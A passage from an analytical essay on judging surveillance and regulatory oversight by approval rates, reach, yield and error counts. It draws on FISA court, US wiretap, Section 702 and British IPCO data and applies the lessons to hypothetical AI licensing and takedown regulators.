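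Clarke's argument seriously weakens the use of the approval rate as proof of a rubber stamp. It gives little support to the view that the court is strict, because Clarke claims only that the rate isn't evidence of neglect.

The three premises could all be true in the country with the lax judge. It may even be unfair to call its agency careless. An agency that knows what its judge will accept has good reason to file every request he would approve, and a lax judge approves nearly everything. The effort of applying discourages requests that are unlikely to succeed or not worth the trouble. A request for an unlawful wiretap may be neither, since the wiretap could be very valuable to the agency and this judge would almost certainly approve it. The senior signatures that Alston & Bird describe are evidence that the government badly wanted the surveillance, not that it was entitled to it.

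A high approval rate can also hide too much strictness. Suppose a third judge demands far more evidence than the law requires. The agency learns this and files only 500 of its 700 justified requests, and the judge approves 498. The rate is again 99.6 percent. The two refusals are wrong refusals, because both requests met the legal standard, and the 200 requests the agency never filed don't appear in any table. An AI licensing agency that scared companies away from applying with safe models would look just as generous by its approval rate.

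### The critics' reply and the judges' defence

Critics of the surveillance court can reasonably reply to the comparison with ordinary wiretaps that judges in those cases also hear only the government's side, so they may be lax too. Clarke accepts that this objection is credible, and that the court's secret opinions and one-sided hearings are reasonable things to worry about. But this objection applies to one-sided hearings in general, so the critics should be willing to make it about ordinary wiretaps as well.

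The FISA court's judges defend its high approval rate by saying that they make the government change its requests, as Judge Walton told senators in 2013. *The Data on FISA Warrants* (Brenner, 2013) goes further and says that the court "bounces" a quarter of applications. That overstates what Walton's figure of 24.4 percent shows, because the figure included applications where only the supporting information changed.

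Brenner, a former inspector general of the National Security Agency, also thought the surveillance court looked tough next to ordinary courts. Ordinary courts refused only five of 13,593 wiretap applications between 2008 and 2012, or about one in 2,700, while the surveillance court had refused about one in 3,100 since it began. The surveillance court's slightly lower refusal rate, if anything, counts against his view, but the periods differ and the gap is too small to mean much.

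In *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"*, Lin (2015) suspected that neither the court's critics nor its defenders were entirely right. Officials whose performance reviews might count refusals would naturally show their drafts to the court's staff first, so the court would refuse few applications even if the officials were not unusually careful. A critic could still call it rubber-stamping when 76 percent of applications are approved unchanged.

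Modifications show that the judges read what they sign, but the number of modifications, like the number of refusals, depends on how good the drafts are. The strict judge in the invented example might find almost nothing to change in a careful agency's requests. The lax judge could correct the dates on 244 of the 1,000 applications and still wrongly grant 296.

### Telling the two courts apart

An outsider could watch what happens when the legal standard changes. Suppose a new law means that only 600 of the 700 justified requests still qualify. The strict judge would refuse many applications for a few months, until the agency adjusted. Filings would then fall to about 600, and the approval rate would recover. The lax judge would go on approving nearly everything, so the agency would have no reason to file less. The number of filings and any short burst of refusals would therefore be much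 more informative than the annual approval rate, though not conclusive, since filings also fall when there is less to investigate.

A sudden rule change can even show how the cases that parties normally keep away from the judge would be decided. Klerman and Lee describe a study of private criminal prosecutions in the thirteenth century. The parties could at first settle these cases, but judges then began taking jury verdicts despite settlements, probably to the parties' surprise. For a while, juries therefore decided both contested and settled cases. They found 82 percent of defendants guilty in the contested cases but only 37 percent in the settled ones.

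Scholars disagree about whether the success rate helps detect a change in the law. Priest and Klein thought it didn't. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, replied that selection is only partial, so some inferences are possible. Gelbach (2016) called their view "unduly optimistic". That dispute is about ordinary lawsuits, in which no judge announces the likely result beforehand. Where the decision-maker comments on drafts, selection is probably much closer to complete, and the skeptics have the stronger argument.

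Comparing reviewers' approval rates is more promising. If a court assigns applications at random, each judge gets roughly the same mix of strong and weak ones, however the agency chose them. A large gap in approval rates must then come from the judges. If one approves 98 percent and another 80 percent, they would disagree about at least 18 percent of applications if both reviewed the same ones. Assuming each application has one right answer, one of the two judges is wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates must add up to at least 18 percent. The comparison can't show which judge is making the errors, though, and it wouldn't reveal a problem if all the judges were equally lax.

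The best evidence of this kind comes from Utah. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 search warrant applications that police there filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. Nearly 120 judges reviewed them, and the system recorded to the second when a judge opened and decided each application. Excluding withdrawn applications, the judges approved about 93 percent at the first attempt and 98 percent in the end. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less.

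The first of those percentages partly supports Clarke. Utah officers rarely talk to the judge before the decision, so they often learn what is wrong with a request only when the judge refuses it, and they submitted one warrant 17 times.

Utah assigns warrant applications to judges by shift. A district typically has one judge on call for a week, two weeks or a month, so the choice of judge depends mostly on when the officer applies and is fairly close to random. Within the same district, some judges approved nearly 100 percent of applications and others less than 80 percent.

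That gap is uncertain, partly because the researchers couldn't get the text of refused applications. They inferred from shift patterns which judge had refused each one. This was impossible in two of the eight districts, which they left out. They also included judges with as few as 31 decisions. A judge who refuses 6 percent of applications on average has about a 15 percent chance of refusing none out of 31, so chance could explain some of the records with no refusals.

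Police officers also told de Figueiredo and colleagues that they often waited to submit a request until a more lenient judge was on duty. This probably makes the judges look more alike than they are, because the weakest requests go to judges who approve almost everything, and strict judges refuse fewer requests than they otherwise would.

The researchers also read a random sample of 231 approved warrants and found several with very weak grounds. In one, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat, and the judge let them take DNA from two people although the application didn't explain why they needed it. In a separate sample of very fast approvals, a judge took 39 seconds to authorise the seizure of "a rose gold iPhone" without saying whose. The researchers gave no overall error rate and acknowledged that they don't know what share of applications should be approved.

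Utah court officials defended the quick approvals when The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported on them. They said, reasonably, that a judge needs little time for a corrected application, or for several that repeat the same facts, but de Figueiredo and colleagues found much the same speeds after excluding such applications. The state court administrator added that defence lawyers can challenge a warrant later, though they rarely do. An older study of 7,500 criminal cases in three other states suggests that this safeguard is weak, since defendants got physical evidence thrown out in only 0.69 percent of the cases. Ordinary American warrant review is therefore a poor benchmark for showing that the surveillance court is strict.

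Test applications can check a reviewer even when nobody knows how many real applications should pass. The tester submits an application with a known defect as if it were real and sees whether the reviewer catches it. *Human Subjects Research* (2009) reports such a test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, on the ethics boards that review medical experiments on people. A congressional committee wanted to know whether the boards were rubber-stamping studies and whether researchers shopped around for the quickest and cheapest approval.

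GAO investigators invented a medical device with fake specifications and no proven test history, supposedly made by a company that consisted of a mailbox and fake officials. According to BioWorld, two boards rejected the proposed study of the device out of hand and a third approved it unanimously. Congressman Bart Stupak said nobody at the third board had reviewed the data cited in the proposal, or they would have found that it didn't exist.

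Three boards are too few to estimate how common such failures are, but the verdict on the third board is hard to dispute because the right answer was known in advance. In the invented example, even ten unjustified test applications would do a lot to distinguish the two courts. The strict judge would refuse all ten, while the lax judge, who approves 296 of every 300 unjustified requests, would have an 87 percent chance of approving all ten.

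de Figueiredo and colleagues found only four earlier empirical studies of warrant review in the past 45 years, and they don't describe any that used test applications. One obstacle is that police officers swear to the truth of what they file, so the court itself would have to authorise the fakes. It would be easier to test a takedown regulator, for example with complaints about lawful videos made for the purpose. The tester should mix in some sound requests too, because otherwise a regulator that refused everything would get a perfect score.

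### Why a refusal quota would backfire

A legislature worried about rubber stamps might tell its judges to refuse at least 5 percent of applications. The strict judge in the example would then have to refuse about 35 of 703. Only three of the 703 deserve refusal, so the judge would have to refuse 32 justified requests. The lax judge would have to refuse 50 of 1,000 and could pick them at random. On average, 15 of those 50 would be unjustified and 35 justified. That would leave 285 wrong grants and add 35 wrong refusals. Both judges would meet the quota but make more mistakes than before.

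They could also meet it without changing who gets wiretapped. The careful agency could file 34 extra hopeless applications for the strict judge to refuse. Or the judge could stop commenting on drafts, so that applications once corrected quietly would be formally refused and then approved, as in the Netherlands.

de Figueiredo and colleagues warn that rigid rules for judges often backfire. One example is the "six-month list", which the US federal courts use to press judges to decide faster. Judges did speed up, but they also seemed to make more mistakes, although another study found mixed evidence on that point. The researchers expect little from a minimum reading time for warrants, since the officer would wait longer but the judge wouldn't have to read any more. They would rather have other judges review a random selection of decisions.

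A quota would make even less sense for AI licensing because there would be so few applications. An agency that received 12 a year would have to refuse a model about every 20 months, whether or not anyone had tried to release a dangerous one.

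## Measuring how many people a power reaches and what it achieves

An approval rate also leaves out how much each approval allows. In 2023 the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court issued six orders for business records, and the FBI used them to collect about 5,400 phone numbers and email addresses. In 2025 the court issued three such orders, and the FBI collected about 268,000. These figures come from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A count of orders would show use of this power falling by half, even though the number of identifiers collected rose almost fiftyfold. The 2025 orders had only three targets, so nearly all of the identifiers must belong to people or businesses that had been in contact with them.

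To judge whether a measure is proportionate, an outsider needs figures on its reach and results. Reach covers how many people or accounts the measure targets, how many bystanders it affects, how long it lasts and how often the regime renews it. Results cover the yield (the share of orders that produced what the requester was looking for), any harm the measure prevented, and what it cost.

### What American wiretaps catch

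The US courts publish figures on both the reach and the results of wiretaps in criminal cases. Federal law, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires prosecutors to report roughly how many people had their communications intercepted under each order, how many of those communications were incriminating, and what the work cost.

U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 1,735 authorised wiretaps, 24 percent fewer than the year before. Those that investigators installed ran for 47 days on average. An original order lasts at most 30 days, but judges granted 1,242 extensions. One order in a California drug investigation was extended ten times and ran for 330 days. The American report counts this as one order with ten extensions, while the Dutch review board would have counted 11 requests. The American method is better for measuring reach because it shows how long one target was under surveillance.

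A separate table gives the averages per order. The 2015 table, U.S. Courts' *Summary of Interceptions of Wire, Oral, or Electronic Communications*, lists an average of 114 people and 6,422 communications intercepted per installed wiretap. Of those communications, 1,454, or 23 percent, were incriminating. Across the 2,753 installed wiretaps, that is about 314,000 people, counting anyone who appeared on two wiretaps twice. The incriminating share varied widely, with 74 percent for the single wiretap in one Alabama district and 0.4 percent for the five in the Los Angeles area's federal district.

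The California Department of Justice's *Electronic Interceptions Report* gives figures for each of the 317 state wiretap orders in 2025, so readers can see when one large wiretap raises the average. Police installed wiretaps under 19 of the first 20 orders listed for Los Angeles County. These wiretaps intercepted the communications of a median of 122 people, but the average was 268 because one drug wiretap covered 2,479, nearly half of the total. Only 3 percent of the communications on that wiretap were incriminating, though it also led police to 324 pounds of methamphetamine.

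The incriminating share is a poor guide to results. On another Los Angeles wiretap it was 67 percent, but the phones went out of service before police could seize anything. On a wiretap in Alameda County it was only 2 percent, but investigators got enough evidence to arrest two suspects in an unsolved killing. The share is more useful as a measure of intrusion, because a low share shows that police listened to a lot of irrelevant conversation.

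California also publishes comments on how useful each wiretap was. Of those first 20 Los Angeles orders, seven led to seizures of drugs or money. Six ended when the phones went out of service, four produced no significant seizure, and police never installed one of the wiretaps. The other two produced information about drug trafficking and a killing but no reported seizure. If the aim was a seizure, 35 percent of the orders succeeded. But the comments are optional, and some describe the whole investigation. Two Fresno County wiretaps have identical comments, although one intercepted 178 people and the other 15.

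The California report puts the average duration of a wiretap order at about 27 days, but the county totals in its table add up to 17,175 days, or 54 days per order. The 27 days matches the average of the 18 county averages, which gives Alameda, with one wiretap, as much weight as Los Angeles, with 144. The published figure therefore understates the average duration by about half, and outsiders can detect this only because the state also published the county figures.

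### Arrests, convictions and cost

Across the country, the 2025 wiretaps had led to 5,633 arrests and 503 convictions by the end of the year. Convictions equaled only 9 percent of arrests because most of the cases had hardly begun, so the figure doesn't show how many of the people arrested were guilty. During 2025, prosecutors reported another 1,217 convictions from wiretaps that had ended in earlier years, more than half of them from before 2024. Measuring the yield of wiretaps fairly requires counting each conviction toward the year of its wiretap.

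In Riverside County, judges authorised 104 wiretaps in 2025, which ran for a combined 6,413 days, and the county reported no arrests. Ventura County had six wiretaps and 36 arrests. The Riverside investigations may still be going on, or they may have helped federal agents whose arrests the state doesn't count. An outsider can use a gap this large to decide which county to ask about, but it doesn't prove that Riverside police tap too many phones. Ventura's 36 arrests don't prove that its wiretaps were necessary either, because police might have made some of those arrests without them.

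How often encryption blocks investigators is a more direct measure of whether wiretaps still work. In 2025 investigators encountered encryption on 525 wiretaps and couldn't read the encrypted messages on 486 of them. They may still have learned something from ordinary calls on the same phones. But if the number of wiretaps with unreadable messages kept rising, the case for accepting the intrusion would weaken, because each wiretap would provide less of what the judge had approved it for.

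The average wiretap cost $92,963 across the 804 orders with cost data, less than half of the total. Prosecutors had filed no report for 329 orders, in some cases to protect an open investigation. Two years earlier the average was about $1.7 million. U.S. Courts attributed that figure to a single New York investigation, whose reported cost of $4.5 billion is very hard to believe. That investigation would have barely changed the median. California's average of $41,756 is lower, but it leaves out regular salaries and anything the federal government paid for.

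### Three orders and 349,823 targets

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. A court approves the agencies' procedures and general categories, such as counterterrorism, but the agencies choose the targets without a judge approving each one. In 2025 the court issued three orders under Section 702, one of them a refusal, and the agencies had about 349,823 targets, up 20 percent from 2024.

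That total is an estimate, and it may overstate the number of people targeted because two email addresses count as two targets unless the agencies know they belong to the same person. It also leaves out bystanders, such as Americans whose messages are collected because they wrote to a target. ODNI's report doesn't give the number of Americans affected in this way.

The report does count searches of the collected data for information about Americans. The FBI reported 7,413 in the year to November 2025, up from 5,518. The CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Counterterrorism Center together used 7,724 search terms, and the NSA made another 8,328 searches of metadata, such as who contacted whom. These figures can't be meaningfully added, because the FBI counts a search term once however often it uses it, while the NSA counts every metadata search. If the FBI runs 50 searches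 as a batch and one concerns an American, it counts all 50 as searches about Americans.

The report contains much less about results. It says that the FBI opened no ordinary criminal investigations of Americans because of Section 702 data, and that the NSA issued 4,043 reports that referred to Americans. These figures mostly measure what the programme does to Americans. The report doesn't give the share of targets, or of searches, that produced useful intelligence.

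The agencies make their case for the programme separately. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Value of U.S. Person Queries* (2026), 63 percent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the president's main intelligence summary, contained Section 702 information in 2025, as did 24 percent of the NSA's reports. The programme seems from these figures to matter a great deal. But they give the share of reports that used the power, and an outsider judging proportionality needs the share of uses that contributed to a report. If the NSA wrote 1,000 reports, the 240 with Section 702 information could have come from 240 targets or from 200,000. An outsider also can't tell from the percentages how many of the reports would have reached the same conclusions from other sources.

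The closest figure to a yield became public through the press. The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans’ data last year* describes a letter in which the FBI told Congress that 28 percent of its searches about Americans returned any Section 702 data in 2025, down from 38 percent in 2024. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) explains that this data includes metadata as well as the text of messages, so a search that returned only metadata would count.

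Better figures on Section 702 would help Congress, which let the law expire in June 2026. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explains why collection can continue until the court's latest yearly approval expires. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported in November that some lawmakers want to revive Section 702 through the annual defence bill.

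### The outcome test

Yields can also help show whether a regime treats different groups alike. The economist Gary Becker (1993) suggested in *The Economic Way of Looking at Behavior* that if a bank demands more from minority applicants, the loans it does give them should be more profitable than its other loans. Similarly, if police searches of one group succeed less often, the police may be searching that group on weaker suspicion. Economists call this comparison the outcome test.

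Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, applied it to a highway in Maryland. Police found drugs in 34 percent of their searches of Black drivers and 32 percent of those of white drivers, so the researchers saw no sign of bias against Black drivers. The rate for Hispanic drivers was only 11 percent, which suggested bias against them.

But the outcome test can go wrong. Suppose police search 1,000 drivers from the north of a city and 1,000 from the south, and use the same rule for both groups, searching anyone who seems at least 25 percent likely to be carrying drugs.

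| Drivers searched | With a 25% chance | With a 75% chance | Searches that find drugs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| South | 900 | 100 | 300 | 30% |

Police treat everyone the same, but the north has more drivers who are very likely to be carrying drugs. The outcome test would therefore wrongly suggest that police are too quick to search southerners.

The test can also miss bias. Suppose police search northern drivers only if they have at least a 30 percent chance of carrying drugs, and the 1,000 they search all have exactly that chance. They also search 1,000 southern drivers, 600 with a 10 percent chance and 400 with a 60 percent chance. Searches of both groups find drugs 30 percent of the time, even though police searched 600 southerners on suspicion too weak to get a northerner searched.

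This is the problem of infra-marginality. Bias affects the borderline cases, but the average success rate also includes the clear-cut ones. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) analyzed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that this can produce misleading results in practice. The paper introduced a "threshold test", which estimates how suspicious a driver has to look before police search, and how suspicion varies within each group. The test is an improvement, but it depends on assumptions about the shape of that variation.

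Knowles and colleagues answered this problem with a model in which drivers know roughly how likely the police are to search them. If one kind of driver is especially likely to carry drugs, police search that kind more and those drivers carry drugs less often, until every kind of driver that police search is equally likely to carry them. An average search is then as likely to find drugs as a borderline one. The model might roughly fit professional drug couriers, but it is much less plausible for people who post AI-generated videos, most of whom have no idea how often a regulator removes videos like theirs.

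An AI regulator could reduce the problem by recording how strong the evidence looked before it acted. Outsiders could then compare the weakest cases it acted on in each group, such as English and Arabic videos.

Changes in volume also give some evidence about borderline cases. The FBI's searches about Americans rose by a third in 2025, from 5,518 to 7,413, but the share that returned data fell from 38 to 28 percent, so the number that returned data stayed at about 2,100. The extra searches were not necessarily useless. Searches to meet the FBI's duties to disclose evidence in court cases rose from 113 to 1,081, which could account for as much as half of the increase, and the FBI has to make these whether or not they find anything. The percentages are also approximate, because the FBI counts a repeated search once even if it returns data only the second time.

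### Which milder measures the regime considered

A power can have modest reach and a high yield and still be unnecessary, if something milder would have worked. In California, police may tap a phone only if ordinary methods have failed, look unlikely to succeed or are too dangerous. Each of the 317 applications therefore had to address the alternatives, but none of the report's ten tables covers them. The state publishes the number of phones tapped and the overtime bill, but not the evidence on necessity that it already has on file.

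An AI regulator could quite easily publish how often it tried or considered a milder measure first. Suppose the invented takedown regulator reports that, before its 400 removals, it tried a warning label in 60 cases and found that it didn't work. In 300 cases it predicted that a label would be too weak, and in the other 40 it didn't consider one. The 40 are the clearest problem, because the regulator can't claim to have chosen the mildest effective measure if it never looked at the alternatives. The 300 depend on a prediction, which the regulator could test by trying labels first in a random sample of its less urgent cases.

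If staff only had to tick a box, they would probably learn to tick "considered and rejected" every time. Asking them for a one-sentence reason before the decision, and having an outsider read some of the files, would make that harder. The regulator should also publish the reasons in categories, so that others can test claims such as "a label wouldn't stop the fraud" and distinguish them from entries that give no reason, such as "removal is our usual practice."

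### Reach and results for AI powers

The same measures apply to AI, although the units change.

| Measure | Takedown | Incident reporting | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reach | Uploaders who lost a post or an account | Companies that had to report | Companies that had to wait |
| Bystanders | Viewers, and authors of lawful posts that disappeared too | Customers whose data went to the agency | Users who lost a model or got it late |
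| Duration and renewals | Days offline, repeated blocks | Follow-up demands | Days of delay, extra rounds of review |
| Yield | Share of orders that removed unlawful material | Hazards the agency didn't already know about | Hazards found before release |
| Cost | Staff time, lost income | Compliance hours | Testing costs, lost sales |

Suppose 399 of the regulator's 400 orders each remove one video, and the last closes an account that also held 3,000 lawful videos. That one order accounts for almost all of the lawful speech removed that year. The US export controls on Fable and Mythos would likewise appear in a table of orders as one or two actions. Their burden depends on how many people lost access to the models during the 18 days the controls lasted, and on what those people were using the models for.

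The main burden of incident reporting is time. If companies file 200 reports that take 40 hours each, they spend 8,000 hours. If those reports reveal four hazards that the agency didn't know about, that is 2,000 hours per hazard. This is worthwhile if one of them was a flaw that let strangers read medical records, but not if all four were spelling mistakes in a chatbot's menu. The agency should therefore publish how serious the hazards were as well as how many it found.

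Harm that didn't happen is the hardest thing to measure. Suppose a licensing agency tests 50 models and finds nothing dangerous. Its critics will say that it delayed 50 products for no reason, and the agency will say that companies fixed their models beforehand because they knew the tests were coming. The result is consistent with both explanations, and also with the possibility that some of the models were dangerous and the tests missed it.

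ODNI similarly argues that a search that finds nothing can be just as useful, for instance by showing that an innocent woman isn't the terrorist who shares her name. This is true, but if a search counts as a success whether or not it finds anything, no figure could show that there are too many searches. The agency would have to record which searches that found nothing led it to drop a suspect.

A regime can better measure its effect on common harms by making comparisons. It could introduce a new rule in randomly chosen regions first, or ask companies to list the flaws they fixed while preparing for a test. Neither method will show much about rare disasters. If AI models would cause a catastrophe in one year out of 20 without licensing, there would still be a 77 percent chance of no catastrophe in the first five years. Five years without one would therefore be very weak evidence that licences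 had prevented anything.

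## Finding and counting wrong decisions

A regime can rarely count the disasters it prevented, but it can check whether its individual decisions were right. This is worth doing because the two regulators in the invented takedown example published identical totals, even though the careful one made 40 mistakes and the careless one made 320.

### Right and wrong, granted and refused

Every decision on an application falls into one of the four boxes below. Each box gives an example about a licence to release an AI model, then one about a request to take down a video.

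| | The application met the legal standard | The application didn't meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | Right grant: a safe model comes out; an unlawful video comes down | Wrong grant: a dangerous model comes out; a lawful video comes down |
| Refused | Wrong refusal: a safe model stays blocked; an unlawful video stays up | Right refusal: a dangerous model stays blocked; a lawful video stays up |

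As with approval rates, readers need to know which power the regime was using to interpret a figure like "12 wrong grants", because wrongly granting a license is too little intervention, while wrongly granting a takedown request is too much.

The careless regulator was wrong in 160 of its 400 removals (40 percent) and 160 of its 600 refusals (27 percent). The careful one was wrong in 5 percent of its removals and 3 percent of its refusals. A single combined error rate can't replace these two rates, because it can be low even when the regime is useless. Suppose a licensing agency receives 50 applications, two of them for dangerous models, and approves all 50. Its combined error rate is only 4 percent, even though it approved both dangerous models.

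Filling in the table is the hard part, because real cases don't come labelled with the correct decision. Most published "error" figures are counts of something other than what the table requires.

### A wrong decision, false information or a breach

Suppose the regulator orders a platform to remove the fake video of the bank's head, and the uploader complains. If the regulator watched the whole clip, saw the word "parody" on the screen and misapplied the law, its decision was wrong. If the person who reported the video sent in a version with the word cropped out, the regulator decided correctly on false information. If the video was unlawful but the platform also closed the uploader's whole account, the order was valid and the breach was in how the platform carried it out.

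Each problem has its own remedy. The regulator could train its staff to prevent wrong decisions, ask for original files to catch cropped ones, and check on platforms afterwards to catch breaches. If it reports only "30 errors", nobody can tell which remedies are needed. The cropped video still counts as a wrong grant, because a lawful video came down, but the regulator should record the cause.

Recent British surveillance cases include both false information and breaches. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees the use of surveillance powers. Its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises an inquiry into how the High Court and a tribunal came to receive false evidence in a case involving MI5, the domestic intelligence service. The inquiry found serious and systemic failures in MI5's conduct. Separately, MI5 discovered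 that it hadn't cut off access to a hidden camera when its permission to use the camera ended. IPCO reports that MI5 then found ten more cases in which cameras kept taking pictures or MI5 was late in cancelling the permission. The original decisions to approve the camera surveillance may still have been right.

A wrong digit in a phone number is harder to classify. In 2024, public authorities and phone companies made 726 mistakes of this type when obtaining communications data. Applicants made 405 of them, probably before anyone approved the request, so the approval rested on false information. Phone companies made 95 when answering valid requests. The liaison officers who pass requests to the companies made the other 226, which could belong in either group. IPCO publishes this breakdown, and an AI regime could easily do the same.

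### Reported errors can rise while errors fall

The British intelligence agencies reported 222 errors in 2023 and 333 in 2024. Most of the increase came from MI5's use of bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of information mostly about people it has no interest in. MI5 staff must record a justification when they examine one of these datasets. MI5's errors with them rose from 43 to 113, which accounts for 70 of the 111 additional errors. IPCO says most of these errors were typing mistakes and attributes the rise to stronger auditing of the recorded justifications, so the higher total may not mean that the agencies became more careless.

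The number of errors an agency reports is the number it made multiplied by the share it detected. The detection rates below are invented, because nobody has published the real ones.

| MI5's bulk-dataset errors | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reported | 43 | 113 |
| Share of errors detected (invented) | 20% | 80% |
| Errors made, if those rates were right | 215 | About 141 |

On these assumptions, reports rose by 163 percent while errors fell by about a third. But if MI5 had still detected only 20 percent of its errors in 2024, it would have made 565 that year, far more than before. The published counts are consistent with either detection rate.

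IPCO's explanation is plausible, but outsiders would need the number of justifications MI5 checked each year to test it, and IPCO's error tables don't include that number. For example, if MI5 found 43 errors in 1,000 checks and then 113 in 10,000, the error rate among the checked records fell from 4.3 to 1.1 percent.

A regime can also estimate its detection rate by having two auditors check the same records separately. Suppose the first finds 60 errors and the second finds 50, with 30 in common. The first auditor caught 30 of the second auditor's 50, or 60 percent. If the first auditor caught 60 percent of all the errors, there were about 100, and the two auditors together found 80 of them. The estimated total will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

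Better detection is sometimes only part of the explanation. Errors at the National Crime Agency, which handles serious and organised crime, rose from 18 to 47 in the same year. IPCO again mentions that the agency had been looking harder, but also blames poor training and staff who didn't follow guidance. The rate showed no sign of falling by the end of 2024, and the commissioner took the matter up with the agency's director general. The easiest way for an agency to report fewer errors is to stop looking for them, so a legislature should ask for this kind of explanation before it criticises an agency for reporting more.

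Britain publishes hundreds of errors a year and reported 13 refused warrants for 2024, but none of these figures shows how often the Judicial Commissioners wrongly approved or refused a warrant. Part 8 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 defines a "relevant error" as a public authority's failure to comply with its legal duties, so a commissioner's approval of an unjustified warrant would not clearly count as one.

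### What "serious" means in British law

IPCO found no serious errors in 2024 under any of the powers it oversees, but "serious" has a narrow legal meaning. The commissioner can call an error serious only if he considers that it caused the person concerned "significant prejudice or harm". *Part 8 Oversight arrangements* adds that a breach of someone's human rights is not enough by itself.

The definition also determines who is told about an error. The commissioner must tell the affected person if the error is serious and telling them is in the public interest, which he must weigh against national security, the prevention of crime and other concerns. He must then explain any right to go to the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance. If the error fails either test, the law forbids him to tell the person. Before deciding, he must ask the authority that made the error for its views.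 The affected person usually can't give their views because they don't know that anything happened.

In 2024 IPCO investigated nine potentially serious errors with communications data. Police were trying to reach people in crisis, but administrative mistakes sent officers to the wrong address. The commissioner considered this unfortunate but not significantly harmful. That is a defensible judgement about a mistaken visit, though the people visited might have disagreed.

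Mistakes by phone companies can't legally count as "serious errors", however much harm they do, because the definition covers only errors by public authorities. Companies made 360 of the 1,730 reportable communications data errors in 2024. IPCO passes summaries of the companies' errors to the data protection regulator, which can take action against them.

IPCO found 14 serious errors in 18 investigations in 2019. In 2023 it found two in 11, according to its *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025). One involved the seizure of migrants' phones and the other a wrongful arrest. The errors may have become milder, or the commissioner may have become harder to persuade that an error is serious. Extending the comparison to other years requires checking which definition applies. The Bingham Centre's *Serious mistakes in exercising investigatory powers* points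 out that "serious error" has had two meanings, one used to decide which cases to investigate and the other to decide whom to tell.

An AI regime could copy one part of this law without hesitation, the requirement that the commissioner publish the number of relevant errors, the number he judged serious and the number of people he told. Readers can then at least see how many errors the definition of "serious" excludes.

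### Errors in applications that a court had approved

In 2016 and 2017, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved four successive applications to spy on Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), later examined the applications as part of a much wider inquiry. Its staff went through more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses, according to DOJ OIG's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019).

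The Inspector General, Michael Horowitz, told senators that his office had found seven significant inaccuracies or omissions in the first application, and 17 by the last. For example, the FBI left out that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency and had told it about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers (Horowitz, 2019, *DOJ OIG FISA Report*). Omitting these facts made the case against Page look stronger than it was.

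Horowitz declined to guess whether the court would have refused if it had known. The Justice Department concluded that the last two applications had lacked enough evidence. In an order in *In re Carter W. Page, a U.S. Person* (2020), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court took the government to have conceded that these two authorisations were invalid. At least two of the four grants were therefore wrong on the true facts, which no count of approvals or modifications could have revealed. The judges may still have decided all four correctly on the papers they saw.

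Horowitz's office then tried to find out whether the Page case was unusual. FBI agents have to keep a file, called a Woods File, with a document to support every factual statement in a surveillance application. Auditors visited eight FBI offices and picked 29 court-approved applications about Americans from the more than 700 applications those offices had submitted over five years. The FBI couldn't find the original file for four of the 29. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) reports apparent errors or poorly supported statements in each of the other 25, with an average of about 20 per application.

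The FBI and the Justice Department checked the same applications and told the court about 209 errors in 27 of them. The department considered four of these errors material, meaning that they could have influenced the court's decision. In one, the application described the target as a supporter of a particular group, when the evidence showed only support for a cause. But the department concluded that none of the errors had undermined the court's approval. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) counted another 209 statements whose supporting evidence was missing from the file but was later found elsewhere. It also found that the files for at least 183 of more than 7,000 applications were missing or incomplete.

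These results can look mild or alarming depending on what you count. In the first 14 applications, the FBI flagged 64 of about 2,651 factual statements, or 2.4 percent. But 93 percent of the 29 applications had at least one error, and three of the 29, or 10 percent, had a material one. In its press statement, the FBI emphasised misspelled words and slightly wrong dates. DOJ OIG replied that 124 of the 201 non-material errors known at the time were of neither kind. In one application, for example, the FBI named a country on the wrong continent as the place the target was returning from.

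Lawfare, a national security law site, described the findings as "mostly technical mistakes", none of which affected a decision. This fairly summarises the Justice Department's conclusion, but the department had helped to write the applications, and the Inspector General did not judge for himself which errors were material. The auditors also checked only whether the files supported what the applications said. They did not look for facts that the FBI had left out, and such omissions were among the worst problems in the Page case.

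An earlier finding of no material errors meant very little. Internal reviews of 42 applications had recorded about 390 problems, about 250 of them in the FBI's own reviews, and classed none as material. Horowitz learned that the Justice Department office responsible for judging materiality had never formally received the results of the FBI's reviews, and that the FBI hadn't asked for its opinion. The local offices also knew in advance which applications the reviewers would check, so they had time to find missing documents.

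The auditors chose their 29 applications by judgement, so their results can't be used to estimate the error rate across all 3,399 applications that the FBI made about Americans in those five years. Even if they had drawn the 29 at random, finding three with material errors would be consistent with a true rate from about 2 to 27 percent.

### How to re-review a random sample

In a random re-review, a second person independently decides a random sample of past cases, and the regime estimates its error rate from the disagreements. This is the most direct way to fill in the four boxes.

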